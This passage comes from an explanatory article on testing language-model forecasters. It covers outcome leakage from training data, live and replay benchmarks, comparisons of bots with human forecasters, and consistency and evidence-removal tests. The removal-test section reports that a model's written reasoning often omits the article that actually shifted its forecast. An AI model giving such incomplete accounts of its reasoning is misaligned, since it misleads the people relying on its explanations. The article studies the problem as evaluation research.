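| Surprise events, a week later | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Surprise events, a year later | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
| Wikipedia facts | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Research papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

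The instruction greatly reduced leakage of share prices, but it hardly affected leakage of Wikipedia facts and didn't help with research papers. The rates for different tasks aren't directly comparable, since a model that lists five or six papers has several chances to include a late one.

GPT-4o's improvement on share prices is also less impressive than it looks, because a model can avoid the real price by giving an absurd one. When Liu and colleagues added the instruction, the average gap between GPT-4o's predictions and those of human analysts grew from $72 to $491. Gemini's lower leakage came with a much smaller increase, from $78 to $85.

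Having the model check its first answer and redo it if necessary usually worked better than the instruction. It reduced Claude's leakage on events a week away to 2.7%. But it didn't help with Wikipedia facts, and on research papers every model still leaked at least 38% of the time.

Leakage was highest when the event came soon after the pretended date, which is the usual situation in forecasting. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found the same pattern, with average leakage of 40% for events one day later and 28% for events 30 days later. Instructions didn't reliably reduce leakage in that study either. Training a model to check its answers against the date worked best.

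ExAnte can detect a leak only if it shows in the answer, but remembering an outcome may just make a model more confident. A model that has read about the end of the dock strike might give the strike an 80% chance of ending instead of 64%, and nobody could tell from the number that memory had raised it.

### Fixed, live and replayed questions

Because instructions are unreliable, testers mostly try to control which questions a model gets and what it can read. Autocast, the 2022 dataset of tournament questions, uses the oldest approach, a fixed set of questions and dated articles. This lets a tester score any model immediately and repeat the test exactly. But El Lahib and colleagues point out that the training data of modern models often covers the period of the questions.

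A live test instead asks about events that haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced one, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. The first scores arrive after about 10 days, but a new system has to wait 50 days to join the main leaderboard.

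FutureX, another live test, issues new questions every week and returns results about two weeks later. Even in a live test, a system that forecasts late may find the outcome by searching. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) therefore excluded forecasts that its systems finished after ForecastBench's deadline.

Nobody can repeat a live test, because the web later contains news from after the forecast date. A model released in June, for example, can't forecast the dock strike as of 11 March. Reusing the old questions turns a live test into a fixed one. *OracleProto* (2026) cites a warning in the documentation for FutureX's archive of past questions that newer models may already contain information about the outcomes.

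Daily Oracle is live only in that it adds questions every day. The article behind each question already reports the outcome, so answers can be scored immediately. The questions are new to a model whose training ended earlier, but the bias towards reported events remains.

Replay is meant to combine the dated evidence of a live test with the speed of a fixed one. *Bench to the Future* (2025) saves web pages before each question resolves and later lets models search only those pages. Live Google results determine the order of the pages, though, so the ranking can still reflect later events. The benchmark also retires questions as models' knowledge cutoffs advance.

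*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays 1,568 events from Polymarket with an archive of 18.8 million news articles. A model forecasts each event on several dates and can read only articles dated up to the day of the forecast. If Forecast-Dojo included the dock strike and the strike ended on 24 March, a model might forecast the outcome on 11, 16 and 21 March, with more news to read each time.

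The archive's search program ranks articles by relevance using a model from 2025. The test events began in March 2026, so the ranking can't reflect their outcomes. An article with the wrong date could still leak later information, because Forecast-Dojo uses the publication or update date given on the page, and the collection date only if the page gives neither.

Replay tests must also block other access to the web. *FutureSim* (2026), another replay test, gives models a computer on which they can run commands, so it blocks web searches and download commands. A frozen archive also limits a model's research to what the archive's creators collected, which *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) calls a main problem with such tests.

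| Test | Time to a score | Repeatable | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocast | Immediate | Yes | Outcomes in the training text |
| Daily Oracle | Immediate | Yes | Outcomes in newer models' training text; the choice of questions |
| ForecastBench | About 10 days for first scores, 50 for the main leaderboard | No | Outcomes, if a forecast is late |
| FutureX | About two weeks | No | Outcomes, if a forecast is late |
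| Bench to the Future | Immediate | Yes, until models' training catches up | Outcomes in the training text; search ranking |
| Forecast-Dojo | Immediate | Yes, until models' training catches up | Outcomes in the training text; misdated articles |

Forecast-Dojo's results show how hard it is to rule out memory. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events from March to June 2026. Each model's stated cutoff, or its release date if no cutoff was stated, was before March. GPT-5.6 Sol scored best, but it may have read about many of the outcomes, since FinCutBench estimates that its knowledge ends in June. Sol also scored best without search, which could reflect either memory or better judgement.

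Even so, Sol did worse than the market. Its Brier score, summed over all answers, was 0.546, compared with 0.498 for Polymarket's prices on the same dates. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would score 0.771. Ye and colleagues had also removed events where market prices made the right answer almost certain, which left out some of the market's best forecasts. However, the traders may have had information that wasn't in the archive.

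Searching the archive helped every model. With it, their average score (lower is better) was 0.670 early in an event and 0.606 towards its end. Without it, the average stayed at about 0.77 throughout. The improvement was larger when more new evidence had appeared since the previous forecast, as expected if the models were using the news.

### Models against skilled forecasters

Tournaments in which people and bots forecast the same unresolved questions give the cleanest comparison between them. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus gave 99 questions to forecasting bots and ten of its Pro Forecasters, people with strong forecasting records. It hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then combined the Pros' forecasts, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions. The bots' combined forecasts scored 1.25 points per question below the Pros', a gap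 small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the Pros' lead shrank further in the next tournament, to 0.26 points per question, again well within chance. Judging by these questions, the two teams are about level. Individually, people still had an edge, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in the spring.

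Questions from one season can depend on the same event, which makes the result from any single season less certain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a forecaster in 2024 who assumes that one candidate will win the US presidential election. If that candidate wins, many of the forecaster's other predictions will look good too. Close results in two consecutive seasons are therefore stronger evidence than a close result in one.

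ForecastBench provides similar evidence, but the comparison is less direct. It compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

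However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest systems answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for this on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 resolved questions where the market scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions. The ranges of uncertainty overlap so widely that neither the superforecasters nor Cassi's system is clearly ahead.

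Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that forecasters do better in teams that discuss the questions. The objection is reasonable, though the company has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

### What a good score leaves open

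ForecastBench also shows participants a recent market price for each market question. The price sums up what traders already think, although it isn't later knowledge. Dominus examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. After allowing for the number of entries tested, none did demonstrably better.

On a scale where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, the Institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, but submitting it unchanged would have scored 70.9. The best systems may use the price differently. This is hard to tell, because their developers don't publish the instructions they give them, and a forecast close to the market price could also come from independent research.

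The Metaculus tournaments hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but bots can search the web and may find market prices for similar questions. Many bots also run several searches and average the forecasts of different models. In the spring tournament, none of the simpler bots that Metaculus ran itself, all with the same basic instructions, reached the top ten. A bot's success therefore doesn't show how well a single model reasons about events.

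The live results are good evidence that the best systems can assign useful probabilities to events that haven't happened. They don't show whether a system ordered the events correctly or understood their causes. One bot might give the dock strike a 64% chance of ending by 31 March after working out what the mediator could offer and how long a vote would take. Another might copy 64% from a market where traders had done that work, and both would get the same score.

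## Checking whether a right forecast was reasoned

Suppose the dock strike ends on 24 March, and four models had each forecast that it would probably be over by the 31st. The first worked through the reports correctly. The second had text about the settlement in its training data. The third did not use the reports and relied on how often port strikes end within three weeks. The fourth mistook the 2024 vote for a recent refusal, which made a deal look less likely, but it also mistook the naming of the mediator for a deal, and the two errors cancelled out.

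An accuracy test marks all four right. If the strike had run into April, the test would have marked all four wrong, including the one with good reasoning.

Asking a model more questions helps rule out luck as the explanation for its right forecasts, since mistakes rarely keep cancelling out. But the model can still be right repeatedly by remembering outcomes or relying on base rates.

### Scoring the sources and events behind a forecast

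Chi and colleagues designed WORLDREASONER to score a model's evidence and reasoning separately from its answer. The test has 345 resolved questions, 248 written from news articles and 97 taken from Polymarket. The simulated forecast date is normally halfway between the day a question opened and the day it resolved. A model that can search uses a fixed collection of 14,141 articles and sees only those dated up to the forecast date. Along with its forecast, the model submits its sources and, in some settings, a causal graph.

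The test compares this graph with another one that language models build after the question has resolved. One model reads the later articles and explains how the outcome came about, and another turns the explanation into a graph of dated events. Each event gets a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly it pushed towards or against the outcome, and a second number for how certain that judgement is. The five events with the highest product of the two numbers are the key events. The evidence and reasoning scores are then

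source precision = cited articles that are also in the later evidence / all cited articles

key-event recall = key events that appear in the model's graph / all key events

A key event counts as found if the model's graph has an event with similar wording, dated within seven days of it.

In the dock strike, suppose the employers offered on 19 March to restore overtime pay, and the workers voted to accept on 23 March. The key events might be the cut, the walkout, the naming of the mediator, the offer and the vote. On 11 March, a model could take the first three from the reports, for a recall of 60%. To score higher, it would have to predict the offer or the vote to within a week of its actual date.

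Chi and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4, on up to 120 questions each. These are the averages:

| What the model could use | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 58.7% | | |
| Memory, with a causal graph | 56.6% | | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | |
| Search, with a causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search up to the day before resolution, with a causal graph | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
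| The live web, with a causal graph | 88.8% | | 10.5% |

Search raised accuracy by ten points. Drawing a graph in addition to searching lowered it by about four points, or 23 fewer right answers out of 525. The web may already contain the outcome, so the live-web score does not measure forecasting.

Chi and colleagues write that graphs improve the recovery of key events. The table can't quite show this, because a model that draws no graph has no recall score for comparison. It does show that models with search include twice as many key events in their graphs as models without it.

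If right answers came from good reasoning, they should come with better sources and more key events. With search and graphs, they did:

| | Key-event recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 10.8% | 62.6% |
| Incorrect forecasts | 8.0% | 48.0% |

Each question has five key events, so the difference in recall amounts to one extra event in every seven questions. The difference in sources is larger but varies by model. Gemini 3 Pro's source precision was 74% when it was right and 45% when it was wrong, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cited slightly better sources when it was wrong. When models drew graphs from memory, recall was almost the same for right and wrong answers (5.1% and 4.7%). A right answer on this test is therefore only a weak sign that the model identified the events that mattered. The difference in sources may have another explanation, since a heavily reported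 story could be easier both to research and to predict.

A model can also find the right events and still answer wrongly. Given articles published up to the day before a question resolved, GPT-4o recovered 12.6% of the key events and Gemini 3 Pro recovered 13.3%, but GPT-4o answered only 67% of its questions correctly, while Gemini answered 80%. Chi and colleagues conclude that models have particular trouble turning evidence into a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a similar pattern when Claude Sonnet 4 graded other models' written reasoning. The models were about equally good at using sources and extracting evidence, but differed widely in how well they combined the evidence and converted it into a forecast.

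### What GPT-5.4 may have known already

Without any documents, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the 120 questions correctly, the best score of the six models. Chi and colleagues then removed every question that had opened before GPT-5.4's stated knowledge cutoff of August 2025, and its accuracy on the remaining 55 was 52.7%. The same check removed only two questions for GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, and its accuracy stayed at 53%. GPT-5.4's apparent 16-point lead over a much older model therefore almost disappeared.

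By these figures, GPT-5.4 answered 54 of the 65 removed questions correctly, or 83%. Chi and colleagues attribute this to memory. But most questions in the test resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, months after the stated cutoff. For many of the removed questions, the model may have read about early developments but not the outcome, unless its training text runs later than OpenAI says. Questions that stay open for many months may also be easier, for example because nothing changes. With only 55 questions left, the 52.7% could be off by 13 points in either direction.

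The removal is still a sensible precaution. It just can't show how much of the 16-point drop came from memory.

### How far to trust the reference graphs

The recall scores are low partly because the matching is strict. If a model wrote "dockers back proposed deal" and the reference graph had "port workers vote to accept offer", a program that compares words could miss the match. When Chi and colleagues used a program that compares meanings instead, average recall with search and graphs rose from 9.8% to 14.2%, but the ranking of the settings did not change. Source precision has the same weakness, because a model gets no credit for citing a different article about the same event.

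The reference graphs also contain mistakes. Human reviewers checked 492 events from the graphs and accepted 336, or 68.3%. They rejected 113 for factual errors, 60 because the cited article didn't support the event, 27 because the date was wrong, and 26 because they could not confirm that the event had happened as described. They left the other 43 undecided. If the key events contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect forecaster would score well below 100%.

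The reviewers checked whether each event was relevant to the outcome, but not every causal arrow or every estimate of an event's impact. As a partial check, Chi and colleagues compared the graphs with prices on 81 Polymarket questions. For 75% of the questions, the combined impact of the events was in the same direction as the market price movement.

A correct reference graph can still be unfair to a forecaster, because it explains only the outcome that occurred. Suppose a court ordered the dockworkers back to work on 24 March. Most of the key events would then be about the court case, and a model that had concentrated on the mediator would get a low recall score, even though nothing in the four reports pointed to a court.

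### Whether related forecasts fit together

Some checks need neither a known outcome nor a reference graph. If a model gives the dock strike a 37% chance of ending by 20 March, it must give at least 37% for 31 March, because a strike that is over by the 20th is also over by the 31st. Suppose it gives only 30% for the later date, and someone can trade bets at those odds that pay $1 if the strike ends by a given date. They could sell the bet for the 20th at 37 cents and buy the one for the 31st at 30 cents. They would keep at least 7 cents whatever happened, because if they had to pay out on the first bet, they would also collect on the second.

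Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten rules of this kind. Here are five of them, with how often OpenAI's o1-mini broke each one on questions from forecasting sites:

| Rule | Example from the dock strike | Broken by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 64% that the strike ends by 31 March, 36% that it doesn't | 58% |
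| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | "Will the dockworkers be back at work by 31 March?" also gets 64%, if both questions count the same thing as an end | 56% |
| If one event implies another, the other is at least as likely | 37% by 20 March, and at least 37% by 31 March | 27% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, is the chance of both | 60% for an offer, 50% for acceptance if there is one, 30% for both | 41% |
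| The forecast is the average of what it would be with and without a piece of news, weighted by how likely the news is | 80% if there is an offer, 40% if not, and 60% for an offer, which averages 64% | 47% |

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting them. For a model that gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

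−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and any score of 0.01 or more counts as breaking the rule in the table. A model that gave the strike a 64% chance of ending and a 50% chance of continuing would score 0.02.

Models with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was strongest for the multiplication rule for A and B, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news. For the rule that covers deadlines, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.21. The team tested only a few models, and a stronger model may simply be better at both avoiding violations and forecasting.

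Newer models still break these rules. In one example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to reason only briefly, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026. In a separate chat, it gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%.

Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, because a model can give consistent forecasts without reasoning about the event. A model that answered 50% to every question would satisfy the rules about opposites, rewording and news. A program that used no reports and simply gave the dock strike a 5% chance of ending each day would produce a 37% chance of it ending by 20 March and a 64% chance by 31 March, and its forecasts for every other deadline would also be consistent.

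Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them better, either. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways of repairing the forecasts of GPT-5.1 with search:

| Repair | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% |
| Having a language model reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% |
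| Training a model to reconcile them, using the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% |
| Training the same model without the reasoning | −2.7% |

The untrained model removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model left some inconsistencies but improved accuracy the most, and most of that improvement disappeared when the reasoning was removed from its input. So the written reasoning contained useful information that the original probabilities did not fully reflect.

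### Changing one report at a time

A tester can also alter the evidence and see whether the forecast responds. If a model gives the dock strike a 64% chance of ending by 31 March, these changes should have predictable effects:

| Change | Expected effect on the 64% |
|---|---|
| Remove the report on the mediator | A moderate fall, to 56% under the earlier assumptions |
| Change the date of the rejected offer from May 2024 to 9 March 2026 | A clear fall, because the workers would have just refused a deal |
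| Move the question date to 18 March and add no news | A fall to about 49% |
| Add a report on a new car park at the port | No change |

Sarfati and colleagues ran the removal test on their 8-billion-parameter forecaster. They made 1,303 removals across 354 questions, taking out one news article at a time and comparing the new forecast and written reasoning with the originals. The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have if the model had simply answered the same question again, so a user who read it would not have known that the article mattered.

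Some of those 107 shifts may be random, because each forecast averaged only three answers. The team also measured changes in reasoning by comparing words and characters, which can miss a small but important change. But they found more evidence that the written reasoning is incomplete. They trained a small program to read the model's internal activity, and its readings followed changes in the forecast much more closely than the text did (a correlation of 0.57 versus 0.22).

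When they added a plausible but misleading article instead, the model usually accepted it and cited it openly. It did this on 81% of 489 questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on 15%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Larger models have the same weakness. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the documents included one made-up article, the models reversed between 74% and 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. A genuine article in the same place had about a third of the effect. The made-up article raised accuracy when it happened to point towards the real outcome and lowered it when it didn't, so average accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the problem.

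Judging how far a forecast should move is harder. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasts as the standard. They matched 1,613 news items with questions on Metaculus, then compared the change in a model's forecast with the change in the site's combined human forecast. The best model matched the direction of the human change (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time. When they asked models directly which way the news should move the forecast, the highest score was 49%. Giving the larger models all the earlier news as well made their answers worse.

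These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the test put them at a disadvantage. They forecast on a scale from 1 to 10, which was too coarse to show the small changes that the human forecast could. A program had also chosen the news items by their similarity to users' comments, so some may not have been what changed people's minds.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dates alone by adding invented publication dates to passages and asking seven models to rank them by relevance to a search query. Every model moved passages with newer dates up the list, in one case by 95 places. When human judges had rated two passages equally relevant, giving the newer date to the passage the model had ranked lower reversed the model's preference in up to 25% of cases on average. A model with this bias might rank an old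 report about the 2024 dispute highly if a website had put a newer date on it.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) describes an even stronger effect. The models saw earlier and later versions of the same records, and the experimenters changed only the stated collection dates. With invented records, which no model could remember, swapping the dates lowered accuracy on questions about the later time by 92 to 96 percentage points. The models used the dates, so a wrong date can lead to a wrong answer even when the text is accurate. Neither study asked for forecasts, so they don't show how much redating the dockworkers' vote would change a probability.

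### Which explanations go with accurate forecasts

Reading a model's explanation is the easiest check, but people are not very good at judging explanations. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 forecasts that people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, each with a written explanation. They used GPT-4o to look for 60 reasoning patterns in each explanation and combined the results into one score.

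Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the explanation matched the probability, gave concrete facts and considered timing. They tended to be less accurate when the writer relied on gut feeling, oversimplified, looked only for supporting evidence or sounded extremely confident. For the dock strike, an explanation that mentioned the rejected 2024 offer and the days needed for a vote would score better than "Mediators always fix these things."

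The correlation between the combined score and accuracy was only 0.19 for single forecasts, where chance plays a large part, but 0.51 for forecasters judged over a whole season. The score was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Forecasts with explanations in the lowest-scoring ninth had Brier scores 0.13 worse on average than the recent crowd forecast. In the third-lowest ninth, they were only 0.04 worse, and above that, accuracy varied little with the explanation's score.

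People also rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness. Their ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's scores on the same explanations. The raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a second, newer dataset, people's ratings tracked the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as GPT-4o's scores did, so the difference may depend on who does the rating and how.

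People wrote all of these explanations. A language model can write a long, careful explanation for almost any forecast, and the explanation may leave out an article that influenced the answer, as the removal test showed. A poor explanation should therefore lower a reader's trust in a model's forecast more than a good explanation should raise it.

### A procedure for judging a model

Someone judging a model on questions like the dock strike needs to run each forecast several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

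1. Ask the questions without any documents, and compare those that opened before the model's knowledge cutoff with those that opened after its release. A much better score on the older questions suggests that the model is remembering outcomes, although the older questions may also be easier.
2. Compare the model's Brier score with that of a fixed base rate, on at least a few hundred resolved questions. If the model does no better, its reading of the news is adding nothing to its scores. A large number of questions also exposes a model that was only lucky on the first few.
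3. Ask the model to date the events in the reports and put them in order, which exposes mistakes in its timeline.
4. Ask what caused the walkout, and what would have to happen for the strike to end by the deadline. This exposes false causes and missing steps, such as a vote. After the question resolves, compare the answer with what happened, but don't penalise the model for failing to foresee a surprise.
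5. In separate chats, ask for the chance that the strike ends by 20 March, that it ends by 31 March, and that it is still running after the 31st. If the numbers conflict, the model isn't working from one consistent view of the strike.
6. Remove the report on the mediator, then restore it and redate the 2024 vote, then undo that and add an irrelevant report. A forecast that never moves shows that the model is ignoring the evidence. If the irrelevant report moves it more than repeated runs do, the model can't tell which evidence matters.
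7. Read the explanation last, and check whether it supports the probability and mentions the reports that moved the forecast in step 6. If it leaves them out, it is not a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.
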